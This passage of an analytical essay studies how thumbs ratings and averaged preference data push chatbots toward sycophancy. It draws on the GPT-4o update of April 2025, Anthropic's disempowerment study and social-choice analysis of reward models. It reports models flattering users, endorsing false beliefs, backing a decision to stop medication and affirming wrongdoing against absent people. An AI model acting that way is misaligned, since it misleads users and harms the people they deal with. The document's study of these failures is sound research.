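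The evidence is limited because users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. People in a crisis may be grateful for any answer that is kind. Sharma and colleagues also allow that people may have a robust desire to defer, in which case the ratings reflect what they want. A conversation with the potential to disempower someone may also have done no harm, since a user whom Claude firmly advised to leave a partner may have needed that advice. In *disempowerment patterns*, its announcement of the study, Anthropic says that AI's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

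The team also tested a preference model, a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used Claude to write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The team picked the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large batches of these, a procedure called best-of-N sampling that imitates increasingly strong training. For comparison, they repeated the sampling with two artificial scorers, one that always chose disempowering replies and one that always avoided them.

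With the real reward model, the share of disempowering replies changed little. The model had not learned the strong preference for such replies that the raw clicks would suggest, but it did not reliably disfavor them either. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy. The grader sometimes gave different grades to two replies with identical advice because one added a phrase like "but you know best".

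### People who have nothing to click

If the 1974 supervisor gives the assistant a thumbs-up, the woman who works for him has no say in that rating. If she doesn't use the assistant, her views have no weight in the score at all.

Users often discuss people who are absent. In Sharma and colleagues' data, potentially false beliefs were most often about other people's states of mind. When users left moral judgments to Claude, they most often wanted it to judge someone in their lives.

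Cheng and colleagues studied how such conversations affect the user's behavior toward the absent person. They first tested 11 models, four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and seven downloadable models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. One test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had voted against all 2,000 posters, but on average the models affirmed the posters' actions in 51 percent of cases. The other two tests used 3,027 requests for advice and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, including forging a supervisor's signature. Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

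Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then measured the effects. In two, 1,605 people imagined themselves on the losing side of a dilemma from the forum and read a single reply that either affirmed or criticized their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with either an affirming or a critical model.

| Effect of affirming replies, compared with critical ones | Imagined conflicts | Live chat |
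|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person. After a critical reply, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent after an affirming one. The affirming replies mentioned the other person less often. Participants nevertheless rated these replies about 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, and in the live chat they were 13 percent more willing to return to the affirming model with similar questions. Some described it as "objective" or "fair". Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their opinion of it but did not protect them from its influence.

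Each participant saw only one version, so the ratings resemble thumbs-up and thumbs-down data more than preference comparisons. The study also had no neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues had tried some and found that readers often took them as approval. Part of the gap in ratings may therefore come from participants marking down criticism, which would make an honest reply unpopular even compared with one that didn't flatter.

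Most of the forum's voters had condemned the posters' conduct. Quality ratings can therefore favor a reply that encourages people in a wrong that nearly everyone has a concept for. This supports the point about absent people better than it supports the first premise as a whole, because Cheng's participants were the ones at fault and had less reason to object to a flattering reply than the person on the other side of the conflict would have.

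### Harm that comes after the rating

Sharma and colleagues found signs in some of the 1.5 million conversations that a user had already come to harm. In 0.048 percent, users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018 percent they had taken actions that did not fit their values. In one cluster of about fifty cases, users sent lovers, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

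In the thumbs data, conversations with signs of such actions, or of value judgments that were not the user's own, had a much lower share of thumbs-ups than average. This counts against the first premise, because it suggests that users mark a conversation down once they realize it has hurt them. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs had a higher share than average. Most of these users still held the beliefs and had no regrets.

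A rating can reflect a user's regret only if the user feels it before rating. A person who sends a message on Claude's advice may learn only days later what harm it did, and may never reopen the conversation. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their rates of actual harm as probable lower bounds.

The delay can last much longer when a wrong has only recently been named, because the user may not recognize it until she learns the concept. If one of the women in Lin Farley's class had rated the assistant's advice favorably before she left her job, she would later have had to find the conversation and change her rating.

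### What users write after a reply

Users can also type a complaint, which can express far more than a click. Carmita Wood could describe what men did without having a name for it, and a user could do the same in a free-text box. (A menu of reasons on a report form helps only if it includes the user's reason.) The first premise is therefore false of written feedback. But a company must turn written feedback into numbers before it counts as an aggregate signal, and much of its content can be lost in the process.

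Users often give feedback in the messages they write. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a close reading of 109 real conversations, in which more than half of users' messages in the later turns of longer conversations contained feedback. In 40,000 sessions, Hong and colleagues found 65 dislikes, but also 199 complaints, 4,773 rephrased questions and 10,337 repeated ones. A repeated question carries little more information than a thumbs-down, though, because the user has not explained what was wrong with the answer.

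*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes one way to train models on these messages directly. For example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets something else, and replies, "I said YES or NO only." The method calculates how likely the model was to produce each piece of its original answer, then repeats the calculation with the user's complaint added to the input. Training then makes the model less likely to produce the pieces whose probability fell and more likely to produce those whose probability rose. The complaint can therefore correct particular words, whereas a thumbs-down counts against the whole answer.

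Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, measured how much detailed feedback can improve training. They compared training a model with a plain right-or-wrong reward, with the reference solution, and with a critique that followed the model's reasoning step by step. The critique beat the plain reward by 16.11 points and the reference solution by 5.27. Another model wrote the critiques, so the results don't show how informative users' feedback is. The plain reward was also used with a different training method, which may account for part of the 16.11-point gap.

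Results with real users are less encouraging. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports mixed results from training on users' negative messages and calls these messages a noisy learning signal. The method that recalculates probabilities has a further difficulty with a wrong that has no name, because the method relies on the model's existing ability to interpret the complaint. A model can easily act on "I said YES or NO only." But if the woman of 1974 wrote "you make it sound like this is my problem," a model with no concept of harassment might only soften its tone, and training would then reinforce that change.

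Companies may also summarize messages before using them. Nam and colleagues had a language model grade the mood of each follow-up message on a five-point scale. This gave them a positive or negative signal in about 8 percent of turns, more than 13 times the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the grade matched human judgment in 75 percent of a test sample. They propose using the grades to find conversations for a person to read, which would preserve the complaint. If a company only averaged the grades, it would again know that users were unhappy but not why.

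Filters can also remove complaints. To build their benchmark, Hong and colleagues discarded conversations with sexual or violent content. One model then proposed examples of failure, and another graded them from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including how representative they were. The researchers dropped any example with a grade below 3. These rules are reasonable for a benchmark, but a similar filter on complaints could discard the woman's message because it mentions sexual touching, or because too few other users had written anything like it.

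Researchers can also compensate for the shortage of ratings by predicting what silent users would have said. Hong and colleagues tested whether 26 models could tell from a conversation if the user had been satisfied. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized 89.1 percent of the satisfied users but only 61.5 percent of the dissatisfied ones. A reward model trained for the task recognized 72.4 percent of the dissatisfied users. The researchers suspect that the models missed many dissatisfied users because these users mostly objected to things like long-windedness and emotional insensitivity, which are harder to recognize than factual errors.

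Longer-term measures might catch harms that appear after the rating, depending on what the company measures. In Nam and colleagues' data, programmers whose messages were more negative were slightly less likely to return in the following weeks, with a correlation of 0.15. A fall in return visits could be a weak sign of problems that users never rated. But Cheng's participants were more willing to return to the model that had made them less willing to apologize, so rewarding return visits could encourage the same flattery as rewarding thumbs-ups.

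Sharma and colleagues suggest training on users' long-term outcomes and having assistants check in with users from time to time. A woman who had since learned the term "sexual harassment" could then revise her opinion of the advice she got in 1974. If the assistant also checked in with her supervisor, he would probably still be satisfied with the advice he got.

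## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of truth or good advice, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The users who tried it before launch liked it, but some of the company's testers had doubts. OpenAI released the update anyway, withdrew it within days, and explained what had happened in posts on April 29 and May 2.

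### Five days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It expected users to find the change fairly subtle and put little about it in the release notes. By the weekend, people were posting screenshots of ChatGPT giving them unearned praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another user wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had backed a decision to stop taking a medication, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged people toward impulsive actions.

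By Sunday, April 27, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation. This was the quickest fix available, though OpenAI later noted that such a change affects replies less than further training does. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid new faults. Every user had the older version back by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

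The rollback returned hundreds of millions of people to a version that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also considered too flattering. He had written on X that "the last couple of" GPT‑4o updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one of these was the restored version, which dated from late March and which staff called GG. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in math, science and coding.

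### The decision to launch

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to its training separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates the result. For the April update, engineers made many candidates and narrowed them down to a handful. One they called HH stood out in the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily, but neither they nor OpenAI has given figures. OpenAI describes the results of the other checks as follows.

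| Check before launch | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Replies to fixed sets of prompts, on subjects from math to personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, and high-stakes topics such as suicide | Did not stop the launch |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talking with the model | Some found its behavior slightly "off" |
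| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Positive |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Not yet part of the launch process | None |

OpenAI calls the expert tests "vibe checks". The testers know the Model Spec well but also rely on taste. After hearing their doubts, OpenAI considered holding the update back, but released it because it decided that a subjective impression did not outweigh good evaluations and a favorable reaction from users. It has since called this the wrong decision.

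Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. According to the Times, the complaint was that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem as one of sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never led to a formal objection. OpenAI's account implies that the testers sensed a fault without identifying it, while the employees' account implies that they identified it but had no measurement to weigh against the A/B results. The overruled employees may remember their warnings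 as clearer than they were, and OpenAI has reason to remember them as vague.

### OpenAI's account of the cause

In its first post, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second post is more detailed and more cautious. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each of these changes, though beneficial when tested alone, may have contributed to sycophancy when combined. Its main example is a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift because it sometimes favors agreeable replies. Memory made the effect worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that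 it did so broadly.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries are less guarded, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined the ingredients of HH and "discovered the culprit", which was too much weight on exchanges users liked. To establish this, OpenAI would have to train the same update again without the thumbs reward and compare the two versions. Neither post reports such an experiment, so although the thumbs data probably contributed, nobody outside the company can estimate how much.

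It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had collected ratings for a couple of years but seemed to be using them in this way for the first time. But in its first post, the company had mentioned thumbs ratings as a routine part of how it teaches its models. Perhaps earlier models had learned from the ratings by some other method, and only the separate reward was new.

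### How a small bonus for agreement grows

A reward signal can favor agreement only slightly and still change a model a great deal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how much. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and let A equal 1 if the reply endorses the belief and 0 if it does not. When training is gentle, the change in how often the model endorses the belief is approximately

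change in agreement ≈ β × Cov(A, r)

Here r is the reward, and β is again the strength of optimization. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, calculated over the replies the starting model would give. It is positive if endorsing replies tend to score higher than corrections. Because A is either 0 or 1, the covariance equals p(1 − p) × gap, where p is how often the starting model endorses the belief and the gap is the average score of endorsing replies minus the average score of corrections.

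Suppose a model endorses a false belief 30 percent of the time, and endorsing replies all score half a point higher than corrections. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105. With β at 0.2, the formula adds 0.2 × 0.105, or about two percentage points, and the rate rises to 32 percent. This approximation is too rough for strong optimization, but the exact rate is easy to calculate because training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by exp(β × gap), where the gap is the half-point difference in score. With β at 4, the factor is exp(2), or about 7.4, so the odds rise from 3:7 to about 22:7 and the rate rises to 76 percent.

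The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is equally likely to endorse or reject the belief. If it had endorsed the belief only 1 percent of the time, the same strong training would have raised the rate to about 7 percent. Such training therefore has less effect on factual questions that the model already answers consistently. It is likely to have more effect when someone asks whether a business idea is good, since the starting model could plausibly answer either way.

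In general, the scores vary within each group, and the exact formula uses the covariance of A with exp(βr) instead of r. When β is large, the exponential gives the highest-scoring replies far more influence. A few endorsements with extremely high scores can then increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average, so a developer who compared only the averages could miss the danger.

The formula also explains OpenAI's remark that its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave each signal, so the numbers in this example are invented. The primary signal scores endorsements 0.4 points lower than corrections, and a thumbs-based signal scores them 1.2 points higher. The two weights add up to 1, β is 4, and the starting model again endorses the false belief 30 percent of the time.

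| Weight of the thumbs signal (invented) | Total gap in favor of endorsing | Endorsement rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 8% |
| 0.1 | −0.24 | 14% |
| 0.2 | −0.08 | 24% |
| 0.3 | +0.08 | 37% |
| 0.4 | +0.24 | 53% |

The two signals cancel out at a thumbs weight of 0.25, and above that the total reward is higher for telling users they are right. At a weight of 0.2, training still makes the model less sycophantic than it was at the start, but the model endorses the false belief three times as often as it would have without the thumbs signal.

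Changes that are harmless separately can also combine badly. Suppose two adjustments each add 0.25 to the original gap of −0.40. Either one alone leaves the gap at −0.15 and the endorsement rate at 19 percent, which is still better than the model's starting rate of 30 percent. Together they bring the gap to +0.10 and the rate to 39 percent, so an engineer who tested each adjustment alone would miss the problem. This shows only that OpenAI's explanation is possible.

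### Why judges reward agreement

According to Shapira and colleagues, optimization amplifies a bias that is already in the judgments that developers use to train the reward model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had found evidence of such a bias well before the April update, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They examined 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT‑4 describe how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user. They then used these features to predict which reply the human judge had chosen, and were right 71.3 percent of the time. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, although judges also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen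 by more than about 6 percentage points.

In a further test in 2023, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote replies that convincingly agreed with them and replies that corrected them. The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on both human and AI judgments, preferred the convincing agreement to a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose agreement 45 percent of the time. Human judges also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not experts and had no internet access, so what looks like a preference for flattery may partly be an inability to tell which reply was right.

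The team optimized replies against that reward model in two ways. Reinforcement learning increased some forms of sycophancy, while choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies reduced two of the forms they measured. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings cannot be its only source.

Shapira and colleagues' experiments help explain the mixture. The researchers took many prompts containing a mistaken belief, generated 64 replies to each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. A developer who measured only the overall rate could see an improvement while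 the model became less honest on about a third of the subjects.

Judges who usually prefer agreement do not necessarily produce this bias. The reward model averages preferences on a logarithmic scale, where a near-unanimous verdict counts for more than several narrow ones. If endorsements win 55 percent of the votes in nine comparisons but only 5 percent in a tenth, corrections score slightly higher on average. A strong objection can therefore outweigh many mild preferences, but an objection counts as strong in this formula only if almost all the judges share it.

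In the 2023 study, the judges were not the people who held the misconceptions, but with thumbs data, the user who typed the mistaken belief usually also rates the reply. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this makes the bias worse, because a rater who shares the mistake will take agreement for accuracy. The conjecture is consistent with Anthropic's finding that users gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs. It would also explain how a thumbs-based reward could weaken a primary signal that had discouraged flattery.

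### What OpenAI has changed since

In its second post, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, including problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them exactly and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, give more weight to expert testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model and give direct feedback before release. Under the first of these rules, the testers' doubts in April might have been enough to stop HH. The new rules would have given much less weight to the doubts of a user in the A/B test, unless that person had also volunteered.

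OpenAI was vaguer about the clicks. In April it had promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, states that OpenAI has "changed how we use feedback" and is looking beyond whether users liked an answer in the moment, but it doesn't explain the change. It also says that OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. According to the employees, HH had also done well on daily returns. Return visits cover a longer period than a click, but they would have revealed the problem with this update only if users had tired of the flattery before the test ended.

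OpenAI made a more concrete change with GPT‑5, which replaced GPT‑4o as the default that month. It graded replies for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT‑4o to 0.052 for GPT‑5's main model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. OpenAI called the A/B results preliminary, but they are better evidence than the fixed test, because a model trained to lower a score will tend to do well on tests that use a similar score.

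Some users found the new model cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year. The company had learned to measure sycophancy by then, but it was still under the pressure to increase use that had favored HH in the A/B test.

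OpenAI removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT altogether on February 13, 2026, according to Telecinco's *OpenAI apaga ChatGPT 4-o, su modelo más polémico por ser 'complaciente'* (2026). Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article, reports that by that October at least 13 lawsuits alleged that the model had caused harm. The same article cites a study involving the City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT‑5.2 substantially safer than GPT‑4o. It also reports that the nonprofit lab Transluce found a later model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

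OpenAI's published measurements have since shifted from sycophancy to related problems. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory replies to distressed users by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report from August, includes scores for emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm but no separate score for sycophancy. It also reports that in simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1 percent of GPT‑5.6 Sol's replies complied with policy, compared with 96.7 percent for its predecessor. But live experiments showed no increase in bad replies, so OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. As in April 2025, a favorable live test outweighed a warning from another source. This time, however, OpenAI checked the live test for bad replies as well as user satisfaction, and it published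 the warning on the day of release.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT‑6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to make its replies shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on a test of mental health conversations fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about one point. OpenAI published no figures on flattery, so readers can't tell whether the update reduced it. That same month, the company rewrote its Model Spec. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, it removed most of the detailed rules on style and now wants the model's tone to adapt to each person's preferences, which could include a preference for flattery.

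The sycophancy that remains may be harder for users to notice. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it agreed with "part of that". In a fresh conversation the journalist claimed the opposite, and the answer began "Broadly, yes." This was one informal trial, and both answers added qualifications. An ordinary user would have seen only one of the answers and had no reason to complain.

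### A fault with a name but no number

In April 2025, the company gave more weight to the average approval of users who had tried the update briefly than to the judgment of a few testers who knew the model well. Its launch process was built to compare measurements, and user approval had been measured. The testers had only an impression, and no evaluation that could turn it into a score. The case supports the argument against aggregate feedback in this respect, since the company set aside a judgment held by a few people because they could not yet express it in the form it used to make decisions.

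The testers' situation was still much better than Carmita Wood's. They told the people in charge that something was wrong, and those people understood them well enough to debate delaying the update and could have decided to do so. If the testers had been users, their complaint would have passed all four steps and registered. OpenAI heard the complaint but gave it too little weight, an error of judgment that a company can make about any evidence.

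The users in the A/B test who disliked the flattery are closer to the argument's subject. There must have been some, given how many people complained once the update was public. Their clicks were averaged with everyone else's, and the averages favored HH. OpenAI admits that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. It has not published how many users in the test reacted badly, so it is not publicly known whether they were a tenth of the group or nearly half.

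Public complaints then exposed a problem that the averages had not. One reason may be that a single compliment is pleasant, but dozens of them in screenshots side by side are obviously absurd. The women in Lin Farley's class had also learned by comparing their experiences that each one's trouble was part of a pattern. Another reason is that the people who post about ChatGPT differ from the average user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated the update. The thumbs data from that weekend might show whether the averages eventually reflected the problem too. If ratings fell as the novelty wore off, the aggregate signal worked a few days late. If they stayed high, the company acted on written complaints even though most ratings were favorable. OpenAI has mentioned only "user feedback" and "internal signals", which could mean either.

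The complaints worked quickly partly because users and OpenAI already shared the concept of sycophancy. A researcher had warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for the fault in 2022, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Users could describe the problem with a word that was already in the company's rules. The April update is therefore not an example of a wrong that had no name or had only recently been given one. It is also doubtful that the complaint belonged to a stable minority, since many people who had enjoyed a compliment would probably have agreed that a chatbot shouldn't endorse everything they say.

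The case shows that a favorable average does not prove that nothing is wrong, even when a fault is widespread. It is weaker evidence about faults that affect few people, because sycophancy is unusual in being pleasant. Users reward it, so more ratings make the error worse. Many other wrongs are unpleasant to those who suffer them and would lower the ratings at least a little. This weakens the inference that, if averages missed a fault that affected conversations of every kind and had a name, a literature and a place in the company's rules, they should be even less likely to reveal a rare fault that has none of these.

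The correction was also partial. Users objected to flattery conspicuous enough to mock, and OpenAI removed it by restoring the previous version, which flattered them less obviously. The people most at risk from an agreeable chatbot were in no position to object. Some of them had written to Altman in March, before the April update, to say they were having incredible conversations.

OpenAI's eventual remedy, a sycophancy score used as a reward, resembles a correction that Shapira and colleagues derive mathematically. They subtract a penalty from the reward of every reply that endorses a false belief, just large enough to keep training from making such replies more common. In the example with the half-point bonus, the penalty is half a point and the rate of such replies stays at 30 percent. But the method needs a detector that can recognize an endorsement, which they warn is difficult when a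 user only hints at a belief. Someone must also have decided to detect endorsements. A tester in 1974 might have felt that the assistant's advice to women about their supervisors was slightly off. She would have had no rule to cite, and if the company had asked her for a test, she would first have had to explain to the graders what to look for.

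## How averaging treats the judgments of a small group

The argument's second premise is that the few are outvoted when a company averages their reactions with those of far more users who were content. This could happen even if ratings expressed more than they do. Suppose the assistant of 1974 shows users two replies at a time, and the few women who see what is wrong with the usual advice always choose the better one. Their choices express as much as a preference comparison can. Whether those choices change the model then depends on how training combines them with everyone else's.

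### Hidden context and the Borda count

A reward model usually has no data on who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this kind of missing information hidden context, which is anything that influences a person's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. The standard a rater applied is also hidden context if some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness.

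Their example is an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. Its makers ask users, among other things, whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content. The reward model has no data on income, so it can only learn that most users prefer responses that don't mention the grant, and training makes the assistant mention it less often. The majority gains a little convenience, but low-income students may not learn how they could afford college.

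Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks replies by their Borda count. Jean-Charles de Borda championed this voting rule in the 18th century. In an election, a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks a rival lower. For chatbot replies, the definition is

Borda count of A = average, over all candidate replies, of the share of people who prefer A to that reply

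The theorem holds when the developer has unlimited comparisons, pairs candidate replies at random, and uses a reward model that can give any reply any score. Real reward models learn from sparse data and have to generalize to replies nobody has compared, so the theorem describes a tendency and doesn't predict every score.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training adjusts the scores until no small change would improve the fit to people's choices. At that point, each reply's average predicted win rate, according to the Bradley-Terry formula, equals its actual average win rate:

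average over c of 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(c)))) = Borda count of A

Every reply is compared with the same set of rivals c, so the left side of the equation is the same increasing function of each reply's score. A reply with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

The Borda count is often a sensible guide. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it ranks replies by their average benefit to users if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every reply. This is roughly true of the recipe without salt, since cooks differ in how much they mind the omission but hardly anyone prefers it. The Borda ranking can differ from the ranking by average benefit when hidden context affects some replies more than others, as income does with the Pell Grant.

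### Ninety-eight percent against two

A numerical example shows how far they can diverge. Suppose that 98 percent of users gain 1 unit of benefit from getting reply A instead of reply B, and that the other 2 percent lose 100 units. The average effect of giving A is

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02

so users as a whole are better off with B. But in comparisons, A wins 98 percent of the time. The reward model gives it a lead of ln(0.98/0.02) = ln 49, or about 3.9 points.

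The size of the minority's loss has no effect on this lead. If the 2 percent lost 10,000 units, they would still choose B and the data would be identical. A better training method can't solve this problem, because the comparisons don't record how large the loss is. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two equally large groups and two replies, one of which is worth 0 to everyone. In one case, the other reply is worth 3 to the first group and −1 to the second, for an average of +1. In another case, it is worth 1 and −3, for an average of −1. People's choices split evenly in both cases, so a developer couldn't tell the cases apart even with unlimited comparisons.

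A company could ask people how strongly they feel, but would then have to trust their answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A wrong like the one Carmita Wood suffered is also more than a very large loss.

The minority can lose again when the developer trains the language model on these scores. The result depends on beta (the strength of optimization) and on how often the starting model gave each reply. This table shows how often the trained model gives reply B.

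| Share of B in the starting model | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.0004% |

If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 1, the trained model gives A 98 percent of the time and B 2 percent of the time, matching the minority's 2 percent share. At β = 2, it gives A 99.96 percent of the time and B about once in 2,400 replies. The bottom row is closer to the assistant of 1974, which would rarely have given the better advice even before this training.

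Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme result "preference collapse". If 51 percent of people prefer one reply and the developer maximizes reward without penalizing departures from the starting model, the trained model gives that reply every time. The usual penalty does not remove the problem, because it pulls the result toward the starting model's tendencies, even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In extreme cases, the minority's reply can still nearly disappear. Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a term that rewards variety, which in theory makes the model's output match the reward model's proportions. In the example, this would return B to 2 percent, whatever the starting model did. In their experiments, the change reduced a measure of mismatch by 29 percent for one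 small model and 41 percent for another.

The minority may lose some of its influence before the reward model is trained. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. With three randomly chosen judges, a group of 2 percent would supply at least two of them, and so make the label favor B, for about 0.12 percent of pairs instead of 2 percent. Keeping only the majority's choice also changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, in which the reward model ranks replies by how many other replies they beat in majority votes.

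### When an average can favor the few

The Borda count can rank one reply above another that most people prefer. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60 percent of people value reply A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value reply B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, while everyone values reply C at 2. Sixty percent prefer A to B, but B has the higher Borda count (0.60 against 0.57) because more people prefer B to C than prefer A to C. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule favors broad acceptability over intense support, so it ranks divisive replies lower. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, suggest that this is one reason chatbots sound like "the safe average".

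A group of 40 percent can therefore sometimes defeat a reply that most people prefer, but a group of 2 percent can do so only under unusually favorable conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count is an average of percentiles. Each person contributes a reply's position among all the candidates in their own ranking, so a strong dislike can count for more if the person ranks many other replies above the disliked one. Suppose the 98 percent rank A one percentile above B, while the 2 percent put B at the top and A at the bottom, 100 percentiles apart. The majority adds 0.98 points to A's lead and the minority subtracts 2, so B comes out ahead. But no one can contribute more than 100 percentiles, so if the majority's gap is larger than about 2 percentiles, the minority loses no matter how strongly it feels.

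The rescue also requires a varied set of candidates. If nearly all of them are versions of A, those versions average about the 50th percentile in both groups. The majority ranks B below them all and the minority ranks it above them all, so the average percentile is about 50 for A and 2 for B. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many near-copies of one answer and that the Borda count is sensitive to them. The assistant of 1974 would probably have offered dozens of ways to tell a woman not to be alone with her supervisor, but few replies that treated the touching as a wrong.

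The premise is weaker when the majority doesn't care, because the minority then has no opposing preference to outvote it. Suppose that 98 percent see no difference between the replies and choose at random, while 2 percent always choose B. B then wins 51 percent of comparisons and gets a lead of 0.04 points. Stronger optimization now helps the minority. From an even start, a β of 10 would raise B's share to about 60 percent. However, the developer would need roughly 10,000 comparisons to distinguish a 51 to 49 split from chance.

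The result also depends on which question the company asks. Suppose 98 percent of users slightly prefer reply A, and the other 2 percent approve only of reply B. If the company asks which reply is better, A wins. If it asks whether each reply is acceptable, which is closer to what a thumbs-up expresses, the majority may approve of both, in which case B has 100 percent approval and A has 98.

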